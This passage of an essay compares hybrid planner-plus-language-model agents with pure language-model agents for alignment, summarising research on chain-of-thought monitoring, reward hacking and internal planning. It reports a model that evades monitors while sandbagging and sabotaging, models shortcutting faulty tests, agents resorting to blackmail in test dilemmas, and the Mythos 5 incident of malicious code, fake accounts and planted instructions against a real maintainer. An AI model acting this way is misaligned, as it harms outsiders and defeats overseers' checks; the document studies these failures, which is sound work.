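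Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found similar problems in computer security. A jury of three OpenAI models judged other models' analyses of possible flaws in code, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the 59 analyses by one model, the jury chose the right label ("correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect") 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Of the 34 incorrect analyses produced by three models, the jury labelled only 4 as incorrect. Two human experts given the same information agreed moderately well with each other. The jury did not include the strongest current models, so better monitors may do well on this task.

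Li and colleagues conclude that developers need evidence that the written reasoning reflects the model's computation, and separate evidence that a monitor can use it. A monitor can succeed even when the reasoning adds nothing. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified answers that a hint had changed, but so did a simple rule that looked only at the final answers.

### Written reasoning in the newest models

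Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that developers could lose the ability to monitor chains of thought. Training that rewards only correct results might make the text less readable, and training models to make the text look safe might teach them to hide unwanted reasoning. New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

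*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card as reporting decreases on OpenAI's standard evaluations too, not only on tests in which the company encouraged evasion. Forkast, a news site, reports that the model's control over its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning that the network can process information repeatedly before it writes anything. If so, Astra can do more steps of reasoning without writing them down, which is the change in architecture that Korbak and colleagues had warned about.

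OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If the flagging depended partly on the chain of thought, some of this improvement could come from Astra revealing less there.

Most outsiders cannot read the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives developers who use its reasoning models only summaries. Google shows the full text in one of its consoles but not to programs that call the model, and Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. Li and colleagues note that a summary can remove doubts and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

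Korbak and colleagues point out that publishing the full chain of thought might also put developers under pressure to train it to look harmless, which would make it less informative. Publishing a planner's goal file does not create this problem, because if a developer rewrote the goal to look better, the planner would pursue the rewritten goal.

### What stays hidden in a hybrid agent

The weights of a hybrid agent's language model are as opaque as those of any other language model. The model's written reasons for choosing a goal or a candidate plan may be incomplete, and the planner's log will not include any planning the model does before it writes its proposals.

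Researchers can look inside the network for the reasons behind a decision, but the results are still hard to use. Li and colleagues found a pattern of activity linked to identifying a security flaw and suppressed it while the model worked. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. So the pattern probably influenced the verdict, but it doesn't come close to fully explaining it. Seven methods of analysis failed to isolate any compact mechanism behind answers that changed because of an authority's hint.

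A learned scorer has a similar problem. Its log might record a score of 0.64 for dropping the vase and 0.61 for putting it on the shelf, which explains the choice but not why the scorer gave those scores. An auditor could replace the vase with a cushion and see whether the scores change. Repeating this with other objects would reveal some of the scorer's preferences, but nobody could be sure how it would score a new situation.

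The hardest thing to find in the log is a good option that the language model never proposed. If each sample has a probability $p$ of containing a considerate plan, the chance that all $n$ candidates lack one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each candidate plan has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being considerate, a log of ten candidates has about a 60% chance of containing no considerate plan. The absence of one from a single log is therefore weak evidence that the model avoids such plans. An auditor with access to the language model can draw more samples. If 1,000 new samples contain no considerate plan, $p$ is probably below 0.3%, which means the model rarely or never proposes one in this situation. The auditor still has to look beyond the log to find out why.

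An auditor can more easily explain why an option is missing from a plan if the agent uses a classical planner that searches for the shortest plan. If the plan does not put the vase on the shelf, the domain file may contain no action for doing so, the action may be impossible in the current state, or a shorter plan may satisfy the goal. The auditor can tell which by reading the file and running the planner again.

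## The same objective used in training or at run time

A pure LLM agent has no goal file for an auditor to edit and rerun, but reinforcement learning trains it to earn high scores from software tests, formal verifiers or learned scorers. A mistake in the score can therefore shape the agent before anyone uses it. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut the developers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the problem has become more serious because large models can reason about how they are being evaluated.

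### One faulty test in both designs

Suppose a shop wants a program that works out delivery charges from a carrier's long price list. The software test checks three parcels:

```
def test_charge():
    assert charge(kg=1,  zone="A") == 5
    assert charge(kg=4,  zone="B") == 12
    assert charge(kg=20, zone="C") == 48
```

A program that applies the price list correctly passes this test, and so does one that stores these three answers and returns zero for every other parcel.

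In a hybrid agent, the language model writes candidate programs, and a separate program runs a test on them and returns the first candidate that passes. To build a pure LLM agent, developers can use the same test in training, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The trained model then writes code without the separate program.

Among the programs that pass, both designs keep the original model's ratio of correct programs to stored answers. The hybrid agent does so because it accepts whichever passing program comes first. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and its ideal result is then the exponential rule that can also restrain a search at run time, with the reward as the score. Since every passing program has the same reward, the rule multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Correct programs gain nothing over programs with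 stored answers. Say the original model writes a correct program 10% of the time for a simple price list and 0.1% of the time for a complicated one, and stores the answers 1% of the time for both. If the rule's $\lambda$ is 0.2, the results are:

| Price list | Design | Correct | Stored answers | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Hybrid, first program to pass | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |
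| Simple | Model trained on the test | 86.2% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Complicated | Hybrid, first program to pass | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% |
| Complicated | Model trained on the test | 5.7% | 56.6% | 37.7% |

Both designs cheat most on the complicated list, where honest solutions are rarer than the shortcut.

Real training only approximates this ideal, because it works from small groups of samples. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same task, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

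$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If three of four programs fail and the fourth passes by storing the answers, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If two programs fail, one is correct and one stores the answers, the last two both have an advantage of 1, so training reinforces them equally.

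The same weights serve every task, so what the model learns here can affect its other work. In a simplified example, one number $h$ is added to the log-odds of taking a shortcut on every task. If faulty tests raise $h$ by 3, a shortcut that the model took 1% of the time on other tasks is now taken 17% of the time. Real networks have billions of weights, and only experiments can establish how much of a habit carries over.

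The hybrid agent's test affects only the programs it is run on. But the agent's proposer is also a language model, and its developers may have trained it on other faulty tests. If that training taught the proposer to exploit faults in tests, the hybrid agent's own test can select for the same behavior again.

### Finding and repairing the fault

Anyone who opens the test file can see that it checks only three parcels. The shop can add 200 randomly chosen parcels, with charges taken from the carrier's own calculator, and the hybrid agent will reject the stored answers from the next run on. For the complicated list, it will need about 1,000 candidates on average to find a correct program, and it may give up before finding one. The shop can also run the new test on every program the agent delivered earlier.

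Correcting the test does not change a model that has already learned from it. Developers have to retrain from an earlier copy of the weights, or train away the behavior it learned and check for side effects.

Further training can work well once people know what is wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent could train the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had not optimised for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and a failure that nobody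 has noticed would not have one.

Developers may be able to detect reward hacking during training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that weight updates stayed in consistent directions in clean training runs but turned sharply away in runs with reward hacking. The proposed method restricts updates to a set of trusted directions. This could prevent some reward hacking even if the test remains faulty, but it depends on identifying the right directions.

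After training, developers mostly have to look for faults in what the model does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the work involved. The company, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Transcripts missed by that search contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which turned up nothing else as serious. A program can search for internet access because it leaves web addresses in a transcript, but a tendency to cut corners leaves no such standard trace.

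Researchers can also inspect the network itself. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards such present-day safety work, partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. These methods still give developers nothing nearly as easy to check as a three-line test.

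### Behaviour where nobody wrote an objective

Anything left out of a planner's goal has no effect on its plans, whereas a trained model's behavior in such cases still depends on what it has learned elsewhere. This is the best argument for using a language model alone, if what it has learned is good.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas to study what Claude had learned. Each dilemma offered an AI agent an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. The researchers considered faulty rewards as a cause, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. When the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on its pre-training, which included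 many stories about AIs that behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test. About 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on such similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so developers who rely on it improve the test score and can no longer use the test as a warning sign.

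Training worked better on conversations in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document describing the values Anthropic wants it to have. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

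Training on documents about the constitution also helped, especially when they were mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In experiments on a small model, the improvement from this kind of training persisted through further reinforcement learning.

If training a model to advise people about difficult decisions makes it less likely to commit blackmail, similar training might also make a household robot careful with objects its owner never mentioned. No clause in a PDDL goal can have an effect this broad. For example, `(not (on-floor vase))` keeps the vase off the floor but does not protect a plate.

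However, the later reinforcement learning in these experiments rewarded harmless behaviour, so the two stages of training supported each other. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training environments encouraged it. They think the rewards themselves must be consistent with the constitution. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or decrease the harmful behaviour that emerges in reinforcement learning, depending on how the training environment is designed.

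In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before showing them examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. Developers can use this to steer what a model learns, but it also means that the examples alone don't determine what the model will do in a new situation, much as a stated goal doesn't fully specify what its author wants.

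In the December update, Lindsey was less optimistic about training than Kutasov and colleagues had been in May. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the May experiments show that training can carry over to very different situations, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

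### The Mythos 5 incident

A test in July 2026 showed how badly a well-trained model can behave on a long task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 of 43 runs for its own model, Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

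In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through software maintained by a stranger. It submitted malicious code to the project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to plant instructions for other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character who was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record with a summary of its progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then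 let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could not harm anyone. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be harmful and whether it was allowed.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in the summary. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models in this experiment also attacked in situations where their answers acknowledged the harm, though less consistently.

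Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was bait, although many human programmers keep such files. It also used the circular argument that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never involve attacking one. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that made the attack acceptable.

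Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. If so, rewarding completed tasks had an effect similar to that of the faulty delivery test, except that it taught a habit of reasoning. They acknowledge that the evidence for this cause is indirect, because they did not have the details of Anthropic's training.

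The incident also makes the May results less reassuring. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, so its training presumably included them. It still gave a sound answer when questioned and did the opposite during a long task.

To see how common such attacks are, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote, correctly, that its tools were returning made-up results.

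Anthropic's newer models did much better, at 1% or less. They were also much more likely to recognise the scenario as an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much the models' behaviour had improved. Mythos 5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in only 2% of runs. When it did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, which suggests that it would attack more often if attacks were easier.

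A hybrid agent could have done the same. A planner with the goal of obtaining the data, and a world model that included the maintainer's project, would choose that route whenever it was the most efficient. But "contact only the machines on this list" is easy to write as a formal rule, and a runtime verifier could have enforced it whatever the language model concluded about the maintainer. AISI likewise argues that test environments must prevent harm even when a model tries to cause it.

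### Planners and verifiers as teachers

Developers can also use a planner and a verifier to supervise training, then let a language model do the planning at run time. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this with small models that can run on a robot's onboard computer. They mention a related system, SafeGen-LLM, which is also trained on verified PDDL plans and is meant to plan safely with new rules, domains and forms of input.

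SLoSa starts with a planning problem and a plan that solves it. Xu and colleagues add a safety rule that this plan breaks, such as a requirement to tighten one nut before another, and have a classical planner find a new plan. They keep the problem only if a verifier confirms that the old plan breaks the rule and the new one is valid, so obeying the rule always requires changing the plan. The language model first learns to imitate the verified plans.

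It then writes plans of its own, and GRPO adjusts its weights according to the verifier's verdicts:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| Contains an impossible action | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Possible, but breaks a safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Safe, but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Safe and reaches the goal | 1 |

Within each range, a plan scores higher if a classical planner finds that it ended closer to the goal. Under this scheme, a household robot that left the table uncleared would always score higher than one that broke a safety rule to clear it.

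Xu and colleagues tested three models on 200 prompts from four planning domains:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-8B | 0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 67.0% | 76.0% |

Two far larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 26.5% and 31.0% without special training. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so these scores don't show how well they can plan.

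The choice of training examples had a large effect on safety. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on plans for problems without safety rules, 80% of the plans that reached the goal broke a rule. Training on examples where the rule changed the plan reduced this to 0.8%. These models were trained only by imitation, and the test problems came from the same four domains as the training problems.

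The trained model lacks the guarantee of a sound planner and has only a measured failure rate. After reinforcement learning, at most 0.5% of each model's plans counted as safety violations. At a rate of 0.5%, a robot that carries out 20 plans a day has about a 10% chance of breaking a safety rule on any day. Even zero violations in 200 plans is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The verifier also stopped at the first fault, so it never checked the safety rules for the 18% to 25% of plans that contained an impossible action.

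Adding a verifier at run time restores the guarantee for every plan it accepts. With up to three attempts per task, Llama-8B produced an acceptable plan for 77.5% of the prompts. It failed on the rest, although a classical planner had already found valid plans for these problems, so the agent still lacks a classical planner's completeness. However, the robot can take requests in ordinary language and avoid long searches. On many of the larger block-stacking problems, two classical planners ran out of time after five minutes.

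The verifier's guarantee still covers only the written description. In 30 trials with a real robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 of Qwen3-4B's plans, and the arm completed 14 of them. The other five failed because the arm placed a block imprecisely or could not reach high enough.

Training can also teach the model an error in the domain description. Suppose developers train the household robot in this way with the original definition of `drop`, which does not mention breaking. Dropping the vase on the floor then earns the full reward of 1, even if there is a rule against breakages, and the model learns to clear tables by dropping things. Once someone adds the missing effect to the domain file, a classical planner stops planning such drops the next time it runs. The trained model will keep proposing them until someone retrains it, and the robot will keep breaking vases unless a verifier checks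 its plans against the corrected file.

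## How much of the decision the planner really makes

Correcting a domain file changes what a classical planner does the next time it runs. But in many hybrid agents, a language model writes that file and much else the planner depends on. The planner can then make every final choice correctly while the language model determines most of the outcome.

### Five ways to steer a planner

The language model shapes the decision most directly by writing the planner's goal. When it translates "clear the table" into a goal, it determines whether the flowers have to go, and the planner never receives the original request.

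The model may also describe the actions, and it could leave breakage out of the effects of `drop`. *Planning in the LLM Era*, a position paper by Katz, Kokel and colleagues at ICAPS 2026, a conference on automated planning, says that most systems for generating PDDL rely on a syntax checker and rarely address missing preconditions or unintended side effects. When a model revises its PDDL file, these systems typically check that the new version is valid and solvable, but not whether it is better than the old one.

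When a language model supplies the candidate plans, the planner can choose only among them. A model can also guide the search by writing a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), language models wrote heuristics in Python for particular domains, and these solved more tasks than standard general-purpose ones. But a planner that stops at the first valid plan returns whichever plan its heuristic leads it to. Suppose the household robot's goal allows the vase to end up on either the shelf or the stove. If the heuristic rates the stove as slightly closer to the goal, the planner will put the vase there, and a verifier will accept the plan. A heuristic has less influence over a planner that guarantees the shortest plan, but that guarantee usually requires a heuristic that never overestimates the distance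 to the goal, and nothing ensures that a language model will write one.

Finally, the model may carry out the plan and report what happened. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, describes a travel agent in which a classical planner decides what to book and a language model makes each booking. The model has access to the traveller's budget, which the planner's description omits, so it may book a different hotel from the one in the plan. A second language model then updates the PDDL file to match the booking before the planner continues. If this update is wrong, the planner will reason correctly from false information.

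### The best of three flawed options

Suppose a traveller needs a hotel for a conference. A language model proposes three, and a separate program picks the one with the lowest total cost, counting each minute's walk to the venue as $2.

| Hotel | Price | Walk | Total cost | Refundable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 | 20 minutes | $190 | No |
| B | $170 | 5 minutes | $180 | No |
| C | $190 | 2 minutes | $194 | No |
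| D (not proposed) | $165 | 5 minutes | $175 | Yes |

The program correctly picks B. If the traveller then remembers that the trip may fall through and adds a $30 penalty for non-refundable rooms, the three totals become $220, $210 and $224, and the program still picks B. A flaw that all the candidates share cannot affect which of them wins. A verifier with the rule "must be refundable" would reject all three, which would alert the traveller to the problem but wouldn't find hotel D.

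The model may have left out D because it searched carelessly, or because its training made it favor a certain hotel chain. The program's log would look the same in both cases.

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as delegated search. In an example from *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), a regulator can approve or block a merger, but the companies decide which form of merger to propose. Even if the companies' interests are completely at odds with the regulator's, the regulator can influence what they propose by announcing which proposals are eligible, because the companies then have a reason to look for something they like within those limits. The main result, by Kleinberg and Kleinberg and summarised in *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023), is that a suitable rule of this kind achieves, on average, at least half the value the regulator could get by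 choosing directly from everything the companies had found, even if they submit only one proposal.

The traveller could likewise announce that the hotel must be refundable and cost at most $180 in total. The language model then has to offer D or return nothing. Enforcing a rule like this is a better use of the separate program than picking the best of the options it receives. However, the guarantee covers only what the rule can measure, so a hotel with a hidden flaw would still pass. The guarantee is also relative to the options the proposer found, and a proposer that searched too little may not have found D.

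Asking a second language model for proposals would help if it left out different things, but models trained on similar text may have the same gaps. Users also have limited power to widen the range of proposals. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a model's alignment fixes the range of options it will recommend, and that a company using the model can shift the model's behaviour within that range but cannot control the range. A hybrid agent built on a bought model inherits these limits, including useful ones such as a refusal to propose anything illegal.

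### Whether anyone would notice

A planner or verifier catches some of a language model's errors whether they are accidental or deliberate. Other errors produce a formally correct result.

| What the model supplies | Errors that the formal checks can catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A goal that no plan can reach | A reachable goal that nobody wanted |
| Action descriptions | Invalid syntax, or a task with no solution | A missing side effect |
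| Candidate plans | Impossible or forbidden steps | A better plan that the model left out |
| A search heuristic | Any invalid plan that results | A preference for one valid plan over another |
| Reports of what happened | Reports that conflict with the plan | A false report that fits the plan |

Detecting the errors in the last column requires information from a source other than the language model. If the hotel list comes directly from a booking site, a planner that searches the whole list will find D whatever the language model proposes. If people wrote the description of `drop`, a language model that writes only the goal cannot hide the breakage. So how well the planner can correct a misaligned language model depends largely on how many of the planner's inputs came from that model.

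To deliberately steer the planner into breaking a vase without asking for it, a language model would have to write an innocent-looking goal whose shortest plan breaks the vase. That requires predicting what the planner will do, so the danger depends partly on how well language models can plan and whether they can do so without writing the plan down.

### Planning inside language models

When a language model writes a sentence, it may choose an early word to suit a later one. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain that an internal feature, a pattern of activity standing for a concept, represented "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. When the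 Anthropic researchers altered this feature, both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it changed.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to prepare for it. They argue that being able to predict the model's future words from its internal activity is not enough, since a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but has no need to plan. In one test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only if "accountant" is coming. Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an". Switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features where models had failed made "an" more likely. With rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time,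 but Hanna and Ameisen did not find them preparing for the rhyme as Claude had.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the second line's rhyme from the model's internal activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, which did not use the information at the line break as a plan and instead took the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever they needed it.

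In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that is closer to what agents do. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model 253 programming tasks, each with two to four sub-tasks, and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carried information about the next sub-task. They could use these heads' outputs to describe that sub-task in words, and the description was right more than 90% of the time about three tokens before the code for it began. When they transplanted the same activity into the model as it worked on a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same operation in that language's syntax.

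As it worked, the model reread the task description and compared it with the code so far to determine what remained. It did not appear to hold its goal in memory. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger group of these heads read from the description, the model switched to a different sub-task about 94% of the time. This is mildly encouraging for alignment, since people can edit a goal that the model rereads from text. But the prompts in these tasks listed every sub-goal, so the experiment cannot show where a model would get a goal that nobody had written down.

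Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried their method on a model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. That training had made the model behave badly on other subjects too. When a user said they'd had enough of their husband and asked what to do, the readout just before the reply contained advice to end the relationship without looking back. The original model's readout was milder. A tool like this could in principle reveal a proposer's aim before the proposer writes a goal file. So far the evidence is a handful of examples, and the readouts did not always match the replies.

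A model may not choose the better action even when it has the information to identify it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three models that navigated a small grid and shopped on a simulated website. In 34% to 58% of the grid decisions and 40% to 44% of the shopping decisions, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity identified the better action when the model chose a worse one. The reverse was much rarer. When they used the formula to nudge one model's choices, its average shopping reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

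The formula was fitted to examples with known answers, so it may extract a judgement that the model never makes. Still, the result supports having a separate selector, which could use information that the model does not. It also means that finding a good plan inside a proposer would not guarantee that the proposer acts on it.

Together, these studies suggest that language models sometimes plan internally. The planning they found mostly covers the next few words or the next sub-task, and it varies considerably between models. None of the studies tested whether a model can predict how a separate planner will respond to a goal.

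### From "LLMs can't plan" to rivalling planners

In 2024, it seemed far-fetched that a proposer could anticipate a planner. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that year that language models retrieve approximate plans from memory instead of working them out. They cited tests in which GPT-4 solved about 34% of a set of block-stacking tasks, but only about 4% when misleading names replaced the usual ones, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

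Scores rose quickly once developers trained models to reason at length. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 59% of their classical planning tasks, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Later that year, Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many of their 360 tasks as LAMA, a classical planner that researchers often use as a baseline. GPT-5 became much weaker when random strings replaced the names. Their newer results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost closes that gap:

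| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. For example, it identified a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid as Sokoban. Memory may have helped it in those domains, but in the other four it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names, so memory cannot explain most of its success. But its ability is uneven. In a domain about planetary rovers, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the classical planner that did best overall solved 31.

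Writing a complete plan is also different from acting step by step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) described 50 tasks to language models in ordinary language and checked every action against a PDDL model they could not see. When a model had to write the whole plan before acting, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When it acted one step at a time, and any impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. The step-by-step agents could have planned first but mostly didn't, and they checked the current state before only 7% of their actions.

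The agents also recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks. When acting step by step, they usually carried on until they attempted something impossible. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 among them, are old and were not trained for long reasoning, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. This type of failure still matters for alignment, because an agent that does not realise a task is impossible within the rules may break one. A complete planner, given enough time and a finite description, can establish that no permissible plan exists.

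*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why progress may be uneven. The study gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning and found two separate abilities. The first is judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, which improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second is working out which states are reachable at all, and which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. This second ability barely improved, and strength in the first did not make up for weakness in it. Many safety questions depend on the second ability, such as whether the robot could ever end up in the nursery with a knife. The study did not test the largest models, which may do better.

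### When a language model writes the planner

Katz and colleagues propose using language models to build planners instead of asking them for plans. A model could write the parts of a search program, a PDDL description for an existing planner, or a program that solves a whole family of tasks directly. People would test the result, which would then run without calling the model again, saving the cost of using it on every task.

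*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write planners in Python and an evolutionary search to favour versions that produced shorter plans. Across eight domains, the programs averaged 0.91 on a measure of plan quality, compared with 0.93 for leading classical planners and 0.64 for a language model that reasoned through each task in writing. The programs took about half a second per task and cost $1.82 per domain to generate. *PDDLCoder*, which repeatedly tests and repairs its own PDDL files, also produced more workable plans than language models that planned directly.

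The main benefit for alignment, as with plan critics written by language models, is that people can test a fixed program in advance. But a program written by a language model is not an independent check on that model, and a mistake or deliberate bias in the program affects every task it handles. Murray and colleagues' search also favours short plans, so it could select a program that drops the vase for the same reason that a classical planner drops it. A verifier can still reject invalid plans from such a program, but it adds little if the same model wrote the verifier's rules.

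### Whether a separate planner is worth its cost

Daneshi and colleagues argue that planners should direct language-model agents even as those agents improve. They think agents are good at short tasks with missing details, such as choosing a flight, but should not manage long sequences of tasks. A planner can manage the sequence and treat each call to an agent as a single action. The agents are also easy to reuse. For example, the same booking agent handles flights, taxis and hotels, and only the text it receives changes. After a failure, an agent could also suggest what is missing from the planner's description.

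The travel demonstration shows that such a system can run, but the paper gives no success rates and acknowledges that the demonstration does not address the main difficulties it identifies. These include the planner's need to trust the agents' reports about the world and its inability to fully control how an agent carries out a step. The paper compares the planner's role to designing rules for participants who may not behave rationally, which gives much less control than choosing every action.

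The opposing case is that general learned systems need less of this structure. Someone has to describe the world to a classical planner in advance, and Katz and colleagues list ordinary requests that make this difficult. "Pay all my friends back" involves an unknown number of people, and whether a payment is possible may depend on a reply from the payment service. A language model can deal with such requests as they unfold. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the choice of model mattered more than the structure around it. Average success at writing complete plans ranged from 17% to 61% across models, but only from 28% to 48% across prompting methods. The most elaborate method used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and did worse for three of the four models. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), which used recent frontier models to control robots, a separate planning step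 made tasks take longer without improving performance.

In these last two studies, the added structure was further calls to language models, with no classical planner. They are good evidence against adding a planning stage merely to get more tasks done, but they do not measure the assurance a sound planner or verifier offers that certain things will not happen.

A company deciding whether to pay for that assurance will compare its cost with the losses it prevents. If a check costs $c$ per task and lowers the probability of a violation from $p$ to $q$, and each violation costs the company $L$, the check pays for itself when

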